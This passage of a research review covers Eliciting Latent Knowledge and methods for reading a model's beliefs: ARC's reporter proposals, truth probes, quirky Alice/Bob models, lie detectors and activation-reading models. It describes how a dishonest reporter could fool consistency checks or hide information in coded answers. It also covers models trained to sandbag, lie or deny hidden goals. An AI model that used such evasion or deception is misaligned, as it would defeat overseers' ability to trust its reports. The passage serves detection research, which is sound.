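The simulator reports both events together 25 times less often than independence would imply. A developer could penalise this correlation without knowing how X works, needing only to see that the diamond appears safe more often with X than people expect. For features where the diamond appears safe less often than expected, the correlation that identifies the simulator has the opposite sign.

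A bad reporter can learn to pass this check. It starts with the simulator's answers, looks for groups of facts where they would produce a telltale correlation, and changes some answers to hide it. In the example, it could report tampering in 29.3% of cases, a safe diamond in 29.3% and both in 8.6%. The two would look independent, and the diamond would still appear safe in exactly half of the cases. But the reporter would report a safe diamond 29 times as often as the predictor does.

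To shift its answers the right way, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. It could find these errors by running the predictor many times, but that might take longer than translating. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could instead use a model only twice the size of the human's, which would catch many of the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, the extra computation is negligible.

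They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight". A reporter that doesn't know which other episodes the developer will compare has to keep its answers consistent across exponentially many of them. In an encouraging parallel from complexity theory, an examiner who questions two witnesses separately can verify far more than one who questions a single witness. Some probing methods also use consistency, for instance by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. A human simulator can easily meet that requirement, because people's beliefs roughly satisfy it.

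### Making the answers useful

In the most common type of prize-winning entry, a reporter's answers have to help a second AI. These entries work best when the second AI's computing power is limited. A reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers conveys information about that state, but a second AI with limited computing power might be unable to extract it.

The reporter could instead use a simple code, for example by varying the wording of its answers. Restricting it to short answers from a fixed list makes this harder, as do consistency checks on facts people are unsure about. The reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts the footage leaves open. The Alignment Research Center points out that whether tampering occurred is often such a fact, so a reporter might use its answer to that question as part of the code.

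If the second AI has to forecast the footage from the answers alone, all the useful information must pass through those answers. Suppose a fake screen hides a theft and later falls over. A translator's answers would let the second AI forecast an empty pedestal, while those of a simulator that expects the screen to stay up would not. The drawback is lower accuracy, because a predictor may know things that help with the forecast but that no human question covers. The second AI would not get this information unless the reporter hid it in its answers in code.

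Other entries made the predictor hand part of its work to a model that reasons like a person. The predictor describes the situation in human terms and uses the human-like model's conclusions. Describing the situation honestly seems the natural way to get useful help, but the predictor could instead describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and make the computer's output crucial to what happens next. The human-like model would then do that calculation while reasoning about the imaginary room.

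Another proposal puts the bottleneck before the reporter. It compresses the predictor's state so that the result can still be used to answer many questions, but another model can no longer reconstruct the footage from it. The best possible compression may itself simulate a human, because it can then discard everything that has no meaning to a person. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that such a compression is computationally feasible, and it acknowledges that the proposal makes the task harder for a bad reporter.

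Another family of entries penalises changes in a reporter instead of its total size. The developer trains a series of increasingly powerful predictors and adapts the reporter to each in turn. Suppose the translator grows from nothing to 8 million bits in ten equal steps, while a human simulator takes 5 million. A penalty on total size would eventually select the simulator, whereas a penalty on each change would keep the translator. Each update to the translator adds 0.8 million bits, while switching to the simulator would take 5 million.

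This works only if the predictor's way of representing the world changes gradually. A predictor might start to average its old method with an entirely new one, giving the new one a tiny weight at first. If translating the new method takes 6 million bits from the start, adding a simulator for it takes fewer bits. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest.

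### Several reporters and any alarm

Combining penalties on one reporter may not be enough. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the features that cause trouble and asks for a method that works when they are all present at once. In that case, human inference takes little computation, the viewer's belief can sometimes be predicted before the truth can, and the predictor is huge but has a short description.

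For practical use, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. The reporters would differ in their penalties, architectures and training data. Some would learn from a small set of extremely careful labels, and others from questions designed to be as hard as possible for a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues would also try combining penalties, including time with late activations, and size with specificity and time.

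They would heed a single alarm because they expect a reporter that does well in training and badly elsewhere to be doing something like simulating a human, and such a reporter errs by saying that all is well. If one reporter describes a theft that no viewer could have seen, it probably learned of the theft from the predictor. This reasoning no longer holds if the developer rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

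Suppose there are 20 reporters, each with a 10% chance of being a translator. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one is a translator is 88%. But if a single feature of the predictor defeats every penalty, 20 reporters are no better than one. False alarms also add up. If each reporter wrongly rejects 1% of safe plans, independently of the others, together they reject 18%.

Some contest entries proposed the opposite, keeping only the reporters that agreed with the rest. If two of 20 reporters were translators, this would discard the two the developer needs. The Alignment Research Center adds that if training already favors human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favor them further.

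### What has become of these ideas

Later experiments on ELK, such as those by Mallen and colleagues and by Roger and colleagues, mainly tested how probes and other detectors generalise from trusted examples. Evaluation-conditioned training resembles another group of contest entries. The Alignment Research Center objected to those entries because the model might learn to imitate an evaluator who was somewhat better than any it had trained with but could still miss some tampering.

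The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved away from training reporters. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes its current plan, which is to estimate from a model's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate must not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's researchers conjecture that, averaged over networks with random weights, such methods can always match the accuracy of running the network on random inputs. They have an algorithm that beats random sampling for multilayer random networks. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, calls work on these random networks the agenda's "one concrete result". Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that an estimator has to take into account.

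Scrambling remains a concern because it could make a finished network's algorithm impossible to recover from the weights. The plan is therefore to watch training and record each structure as it forms. According to the same account, this monitoring is necessary for probes to withstand an adversary.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who again leads the organisation, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that every behaviour of a network very probably has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

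Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the agenda closest to the SmartVault. It would involve explaining why a model's outputs normally look good, then flagging any output that looks good for a different reason, such as footage of a safe diamond that comes from a fake screen. Nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture, and the Center has put it "mostly on the back burner" while it studies why models perform well at all.

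## Linear probes for truth in language models

If limiting a reporter's capacity can prevent it from becoming a human simulator, linear probes should show this, because they are far too small to contain a model of a person. Researchers have trained many linear probes to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. In these experiments, the language model is the predictor and the probe is the reporter.

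### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human error by training a probe with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

1. Write each question out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
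3. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises hedging. Without it, a probe that always answered 0.5 would have a perfect score. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so someone has to decide that afterwards.

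Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes trained without labels were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA, because the misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models. People can answer all the questions used, which were about film reviews, topics and common sense.

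### Alice's opinion

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Such a probe outputs 1 and 0 for the two versions when the feature is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent. The theorem doesn't show that the probe is linear or that training would find it, so they ran experiments to see what training finds.

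In one experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. On Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, contrast-consistent search and two simpler clustering methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. An instruction-tuned model showed the effect as clearly only when Alice repeated her view several times. Ending each prompt with a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", also led the methods away from the review's sentiment.

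A third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. In the prompt, she sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the answers Alice would give about new companies while staying accurate on other topics. The two clustering methods mostly predicted the real topic.

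Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same kind of activations, worked well in all these experiments. So Chinchilla's activations supported at least two linear probes of the same size, one for the right answer and one for Alice's. The probe didn't need any capacity to simulate Alice because the language model had already computed her answer. Christiano and colleagues worried that a reporter could reuse a simulator in this way, and here it takes only a single direction in the activations.

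Farquhar and colleagues caution that when the prompt states Alice's opinion, a probe could predict it just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in her sentence. That explanation is harder to apply to the company experiment, where Alice has given no answer to match.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model would contain only a few truth-like features that people could list and check one by one, as some researchers had hoped. They argue that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

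### Models that err when Bob answers

Mallen and colleagues built models for which the experimenter knows both what is true and what the model will output. They fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob".

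Bob's mistakes follow rules. On addition problems, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "23 + 45 = 78" true and "23 + 45 = 68" false. He judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words like "not" and "never". He judges whether a city is its region's capital by whether it is the largest city there.

To imitate ELK, Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Alice's answers from activations on Alice prompts alone, then tested them on Bob prompts. In a harder version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Hard arithmetic questions had larger numbers, and hard questions about cities concerned smaller places.

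They measured success as the share of a gap in AUROC that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts (the floor) averaged 0.53, and a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts (the ceiling) averaged 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

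| Probing method | Alice to Bob (% of gap) | Alice's easy to Bob's hard (% of gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means | 76 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 |
| Logistic regression on both answers | 89 | 75 |
| Difference in means on both answers | 85 | 72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66 | 54 |
| Top component of the difference between answers | 66 | 54 |

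Difference in means sets the probe's direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The last four methods use activations from two versions of each question, as in contrast-consistent search. The best method's score on Bob's hard questions ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on film and product sentiment. This range excludes two datasets where Bob's and Alice's results were too close for the score to be very informative.

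All seven methods are linear, and several learn directions with the same number of weights, so their differences come from how training picks a direction. The layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers usually kept giving the right answer when Bob's name appeared, whereas probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe kept at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance. A developer could apply this rule in the ELK setting because it needs only trusted examples.

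Accuracy on Alice's questions predicted accuracy on Bob's well for the two unsupervised methods but poorly for supervised probes. The unsupervised methods seldom switched to the model's output, though they were less accurate to begin with. Their advantage didn't come from their ability to use unlabeled data. When Mallen and colleagues trained contrast-consistent search on all the questions, including Bob's, the share it recovered on his hard questions fell from 54% to 15%.

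They also tried flagging Bob's answers as anomalies. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question were from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Detection was weakest on the three datasets where fine-tuning had changed the model's answers least, which suggests that the detectors were responding to more than the unfamiliar name in Bob's questions.

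### How much is Bob like a human simulator?

Like the viewer of the SmartVault, Bob makes systematic errors that the model can predict. A linear probe can also learn to track his answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and tested them on Alice prompts, the probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers, even though the model was outputting the truth. The model seems to have kept both sets of answers in a form that probes can read in both contexts.

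ELK is hardest because the human simulator makes no mistakes on the training questions, so training cannot reject it. In this setup, by contrast, training would reject a probe that learned Bob's rule, because the labels follow Alice and she and Bob disagree on some of the training questions. The alternative that did fit the labels on Alice's prompts was a probe that reports what the model will output, which is different from reporting what a person would believe.

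The quirky models are also easier than the vault in two other ways. A name in the prompt marks every unreliable answer, and fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers to Alice's version of the hard questions. Mallen and colleagues point out that a real model might always use a single mechanism that doesn't track the truth but goes wrong only where nobody can check, a case their experiments don't test. They also think it implausible that a model keeps a record of what every famous person believes in every context, so Alice's and Bob's answers may persist partly because the training set has only two characters.

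These experiments refute the pessimistic possibility that a probe trained where the model is truthful would always follow the model's output once the model stopped being truthful. They also show some generalisation from easy questions to hard ones. For a question that can't be checked, the developer would also need a case where the labels fit both the truth and an observer's belief, as in an observer-belief control.

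### Changing the truth direction

A probe could recover correct answers from a feature that the model never uses. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to look for truth features that affect the output of the LLaMA-2 models.

To find where such a feature might be, they gave a model two worked examples, followed by that false statement and the words "This statement is:". They then copied in activations from a second run, in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", one word position and layer at a time. Three groups of activations moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". These were at the city's name, at the model's final prediction, and at the last word and full stop of the statement. They took this third group to be where the model summarises whether the statement is true.

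Marks and Tegmark trained probes on these summary activations and then shifted the activations along the probes' directions, which made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, but their directions had more effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to keep the second feature from interfering with its predictions. The tilt can help the probe classify statements, but it makes the probe's direction less effective for changing whether the model treats a statement as true.

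Mallen and colleagues also found that difference-in-means directions changed the quirky models' outputs far more than directions from logistic regression. They tested this by reflecting each activation through the average along a probe's direction, so that "true" became "false" and vice versa. But the effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) added a control for the model's choice of words. Its probe answers multiple-choice questions by picking the option that scores highest along a direction. That direction is the average difference between the activations at the correct option and those at the wrong ones. Adding it to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, against 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter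 had no effect. The probe's direction must therefore influence the answer before the model chooses a letter, though adding it usually didn't change the answer.

Interventions like these provide some of the causal evidence that the criteria for knowledge require. They don't rule out the human simulator, because everyone knows that Chicago isn't in Canada. If a direction represented whether an informed person would call a statement true, shifting activations along it would change the model's answers in the same way. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to repeat the intervention on statements that informed people get wrong and the model gets right, then look for effects that don't depend on the model's representation of what anyone believes.

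### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

Weak-to-strong experiments address the same problem using an entire language model as the reporter, which gives the reporter enormous capacity. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. They then compared the larger model with another copy of the large model trained on true labels.

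When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, even though it had ample capacity to imitate the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that recovers half the gap is 75% accurate. Adding a loss term that rewarded confident answers raised the typical recovery to nearly 80% of the gap. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and no method worked in every setting.

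An average like this doesn't show which mistakes the student copied. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews these results and concludes that the student avoids some of the supervisor's errors and learns others, and that it is likely to learn the systematic ones. If a simple rule predicts many of the wrong labels, learning that rule greatly reduces the loss. This agrees with the description-length calculation, in which systematic errors put the direct translator at the greatest disadvantage.

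The paper's own experiment shows that ability has little to do with whether a model accepts wrong answers. A model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and was often rewarded for agreeing with the user. It accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% after ordinary training with the flawed reward. Describing the evaluator in each prompt, and asking for a strict one at the end, reduced the average to 21.6%, but three of the nine training runs hardly improved.

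Burns and colleagues warn that imitation of the supervisor's errors may be easier to avoid in their set-up than with human supervisors. GPT-4 had little reason to learn how a GPT-2-sized model goes wrong, whereas any model trained on human text has many reasons to learn how people do. They also note that the pretraining data contained human-level answers, so the model had often seen the kind of knowledge they wanted to draw out. Questions that humans can't check lack that advantage, and the model already predicts human supervisors' errors well. The recovered half of the performance gap is therefore better evidence about noisy labels than about human simulators.

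### Do truth directions transfer between tasks?

A reporter for the vault would have to answer kinds of questions that were not in its training data. If the model represented truth along a different direction for each kind, a probe trained on one kind could be useless on another.

Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements line up across datasets "often, but not always". In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", so a probe trained on the first would have been systematically wrong about the second. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction was the same for both. Similarly, within the smaller model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposed in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

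They suggest that the probe may be finding some other feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects association would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true. Training on statements together with their negations keeps the probe from relying on that feature. This is like adding visible thefts to the vault's training set, and it works only for confusions that the developer has thought of and can label.

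More recent transfer results look better. Dingeto fitted directions on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied them to others. Their accuracy was within 1 to 5 percentage points of that of directions fitted on the target set. For example, a direction fitted on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity was 81.5% accurate on a general knowledge exam, where chance is 25%. Ten questions were enough to find a direction that was 82% accurate on average, and using 160 did not improve accuracy.

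These question sets cover different subjects, but in all of them the probe reads the last word of an option and compares it with the alternatives. The vault's owner would want to know about kinds of tampering that nobody has described, so nobody could include the right option in the list.

### Models that lie or withhold

Dingeto mainly studies models that hide correct answers they could give. When eight models from five families were told to answer wrongly, the probe picked the hidden correct answer 70% to 87% of the time. It did so only 28% to 40% of the time on questions a model couldn't answer correctly even without those instructions.

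A probe's high score on a lying model can easily mislead when there are only two options. The lying model always outputs the wrong option, so a probe can score well by reading the planned output and reversing it. One probe scored 98.5% this way. Dingeto used more than two options and fitted the direction on honest answers before testing it on dishonest ones. In this test, the 98.5% probe dropped to chance and the main probe still worked.

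It also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, picking the right answer 93% of the time in a model that needed a password and 90% in one with a different kind of block. After an unlearning method had removed hazardous knowledge from a model, accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model never knew. Accuracy peaked around layer 24 of 43 and fell towards that baseline near the output, much as results from the quirky models had suggested.

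The secrets in these tests were exam answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports worse results for a different kind of secret. The researchers trained thirteen models to have hidden behaviours and to deny them when asked. One model invented citations in answers about AI safety, and another acted on a belief about the user's gender. The researchers also prompted 31 ordinary models to lie about trivia. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

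| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of the fall comes from the cut-off for calling something a lie, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. The first probe also did badly when a prompt rather than training made the model keep the gender secret, so it may never have suited that kind of lie. The second probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

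A language model that read the lying models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the experimenters had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity behind this selection. To show that a model is lying, a researcher must show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Any test set therefore contains only beliefs that somebody could verify in some other way, which excludes uncheckable questions.

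### Comparing probes of different capacity

Cooney and colleagues used a validation set to choose between linear probes and small multilayer ones, so their results don't isolate the effect of capacity. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is designed to do so. It compares linear, subspace and non-linear probes to test whether deception detectors need more complex combinations of features. It also includes a probe trained on each test dataset itself, which shows how much of a failure comes from poor transfer and how much from information the probe couldn't have read anyway.

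In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of probes under distribution shift. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood that is evident from the conversation itself, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. They trained four kinds of probe on these conversations and tested them on 700 episodes in which AI agents did office and computing tasks, sometimes while secretly working on a second task. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores when the reply was "Yes" and when it was "No".

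| Probe | Activations it reads | Form | AUROC on Kimi K3's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last word, each layer separately | Weighted sum | 0.89 |
| Multilayer | Last word, each layer separately | One hidden layer of 256 units | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Every word of the last exchange, six layers together | Averages and products of learned features | 0.98 |
| Axial | Every word of the last exchange, six layers together | Small transformer with attention across words and layers | 0.98 |

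The four probes differed most on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. On the other large models, they scored within 0.05 of each other. Only the step from the linear to the multilayer probe changes capacity alone, and it improved the score by 0.05 on Kimi K3. The covariance and axial probes also read more of the model's activations. These two tied even though the axial probe has the higher capacity, so the wider input may have mattered more than capacity. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set.

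Greater capacity did no harm under this shift, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple. That advice came from studies of what a representation encodes, whereas a monitoring probe only needs to classify new cases correctly. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had tens of thousands of varied examples, far more than a developer might have for the vault.

The agent episodes can still be checked without probes, since a language model labelled each step by reading it, and monitors that see only the agents' actions do nearly as well as the probes. A second group of tests comes closer to ELK, because a reader can't tell from the conversation whether the model is lying.

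| Test | Source of the labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers changed after a hint | The model's own answer without the hint | Axial probe near the ceiling on Qwen3.5 models from 9 billion parameters up |
| Politically sensitive questions put to Chinese models | A judge model without the same censorship | AUROC of at least 0.98 for all four probes, except on the smallest model |
| Denials of a hidden goal | The goal that the experimenters trained in | Axial probe's AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models |

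The training labels here fit two rules: "the model believes that this is false" and "a careful reader would see that this is false". The second rule is a simple human simulator, and it fails on the new tests, most clearly on the hidden goals. If two models deny the same goal in the same words and only one is lying, a simulated reader would have to judge both denials the same way. The axial probe distinguished such a pair with an AUROC of 0.995. Among the experiments on language models described so far, this is the best evidence that training on checkable cases can produce a reporter that does more than simulate the person who checked them.

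This result needs a large qualification, because a simple measure that used no probe did about as well. The experimenters measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting a lie when asked whether it had told the truth. Across the eight models with hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The probe may have been detecting an inclination to confess, which in models like these follows what the model believes. A model trained on human judgements about the vault might be inclined to give the human's answer, and a probe that detected this inclination would be wrong wherever the human was.

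Seven of the eight models were also in the study by Cooney and colleagues, whose probes did much worse. Capacity may not explain the difference, because the newer study also changed the training data, the follow-up question and the scoring, and reported AUROC instead of accuracy at a fixed cut-off. A measure that used no probe did as well as the axial one, so the better results didn't require a larger probe.

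The probes did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model doesn't really believe it has the goal unless its prompt contains an example of the behaviour. When the prompt included one, the AUROC was 0.93. They checked this against language models trained to answer questions about activations. Their explanation may be right, but if a probe's failure can count as evidence that the model lacks the belief, a test is much less able to show that the probe is wrong when the model's beliefs are uncertain.

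Their last model had a hidden goal only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. It then steered users who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denied doing so. For users on the free tier, training had kept it close to the original model. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and flagged 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character answering free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe tracks the beliefs of whichever character is active, and a developer who questioned only the free version would find no sign of the hidden goal.

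## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A linear probe on an eight-billion-parameter language model may have only a few thousand weights. At the opposite extreme, the reporter is itself a language model as large as the predictor. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed training such a reporter to answer open-ended questions about activations in plain English. Earlier methods inserted activations into a copy of the model that had not been trained to interpret them, and were unreliable because a middle layer's activations are unlike anything a model normally receives as input.

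### Inserting activations into a second model

The reporter starts as a copy of the predictor. In the revised version that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) published, training has five steps:

1. Run the predictor on an instruction followed by a request, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?"
2. Record its activations at layer 15, either for the whole prompt or only for the words of the request.
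3. Give the reporter a question, such as "How will the assistant speak?", with a placeholder in front of it for each recorded activation.
4. Insert the recorded activations at the placeholders, in the reporter's first layer.
5. Adjust the reporter to give the right answer, "Like a pirate", a higher probability.

Leaving out the instruction's activations keeps the reporter from reading the word "pirate" directly. The request's activations still carry traces of the instruction, because the predictor's attention mechanism passes information forward from earlier words. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the 16,732 training examples.

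Training adjusts only a small set of added weights. Counting just those weights would greatly understate the reporter's capacity, because the reporter keeps all the knowledge in the copied model, including knowledge of what people tend to believe.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reporters on about a million examples. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task of predicting the text just before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no labels, since the text supplies the answer. Instead of replacing the reporter's activations, they add to them after the second layer:

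h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the reporter's own activation at a placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it.

### Training without human answers

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits the reporter's input rather than its size. For each word, a linear encoder scores 32,768 concepts and passes on the 16 strongest. A full-size language model, the decoder, uses this list to answer questions. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to choose concepts useful for many questions. The encoder and decoder first learn together by predicting how web pages continue. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what the predictor assumes about its user.

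Naming 16 concepts out of 32,768 takes about 196 bits, plus the bits for their strengths. The original 4,096 activations take about 65,500 bits at 16 bits each. But this limit doesn't reduce the knowledge already in the decoder, and a short list of what is visible in a scene might be enough for a human simulator.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train descriptions by how well activations can be rebuilt from them. One language model turns an activation h into a description z, and another turns z back into an activation:

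loss = average of ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

Their models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average activation would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This resembles the entries in the Alignment Research Center's contest that rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI. The loss contains no human judgements, so it doesn't directly reward copying people's mistakes. But the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a further penalty that keeps the descriptions close to the style of those summaries.

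Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so little information seems to be hidden in the exact wording. These tests would not detect a false statement that the models used consistently. If "the diamond is safe" always stood for a certain kind of theft, its French translation would signal that theft equally well. The initial summaries also came from a model that had read only the text, which is close to how a human simulator works.

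*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out another gap. Training compares the rebuilt activation only with the original, so a description doesn't have to rule out other accounts of the same activation. For example, "A diamond is visible on the pedestal" fits both a real diamond and a fake. If the real diamond's location accounted for only 0.1% of the variance in the activations, a description could leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

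### Three sources of a right answer

The predictor computes activations h from a text x, and the reporter receives h and a question q. A right answer can come from:

- the predictor's own belief, which the reporter reads from h;
- the text x, which the reporter recovers from h and interprets using its own knowledge;
- the question q, which may be enough for a good guess.

A human simulator recovers the text from the activations and answers as a person who had read it would. A developer could hope that a small probe was too small to contain a model of a person. A language model already contains one, so training only has to connect it to the recovered text. Labels on checkable questions can't rule out that training has produced a human simulator.

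In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing benchmarks could distinguish these sources. They call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. One benchmark asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On such questions, Pan and colleagues' reporter had averaged 70% across six categories, compared with 38% for linear probes trained on each category.

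Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations.

| Method | Input | Llama 3 accuracy (%) | Ministral accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter trained as in LatentQA | Activations | 64 | 61 |
| Untrained reporter (Patchscopes) | Activations | 38 | 27 |
| Ordinary model | Text | 64 | 68 |

They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the layer 15 activations of Llama 3. Answers based on the reconstructed text were 64% accurate on average, compared with 61% for the trained reporter on the same layer. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that the reporter reconstructs the text, though this result doesn't prove that it does. Reconstruction also explains how the reporter could beat linear probes without reading any beliefs. A reporter that recovers "United States" can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, whereas a probe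 has to learn currencies from its training examples.

### A model that sees only the text

The accuracy of a text-only model shows how much of a reporter's accuracy is possible without activations. This comparison is like conditional probing with the text as the baseline, and it is fair only if the text-only model is given all of the predictor's input.

Pan and colleagues' best-known result doesn't meet this condition. A hidden instruction told the predictor to imitate one of 25 scientists, and the reporter had to identify the scientist from activations on the user's words. It was 92% accurate, 18.7 percentage points better than GPT-4, which read the conversation but not the hidden instruction. The activations carried traces of that instruction, and anyone who read it could have named the scientist.

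Huang and colleagues' test of secret hints has a similar weakness. They gave Llama 3.1 a homework question about a large prime number and a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When asked, the model usually invented a clever method, while reporters often revealed the shortcut. This helps catch dishonest answers, but the shortcut was in the prompt, so an honest model that read the prompt could also have revealed it.

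*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the text-only baseline harder to beat by asking the predictor about each attribute in 32 phrasings, so that one badly worded question doesn't make the baseline look weak. One attribute is the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

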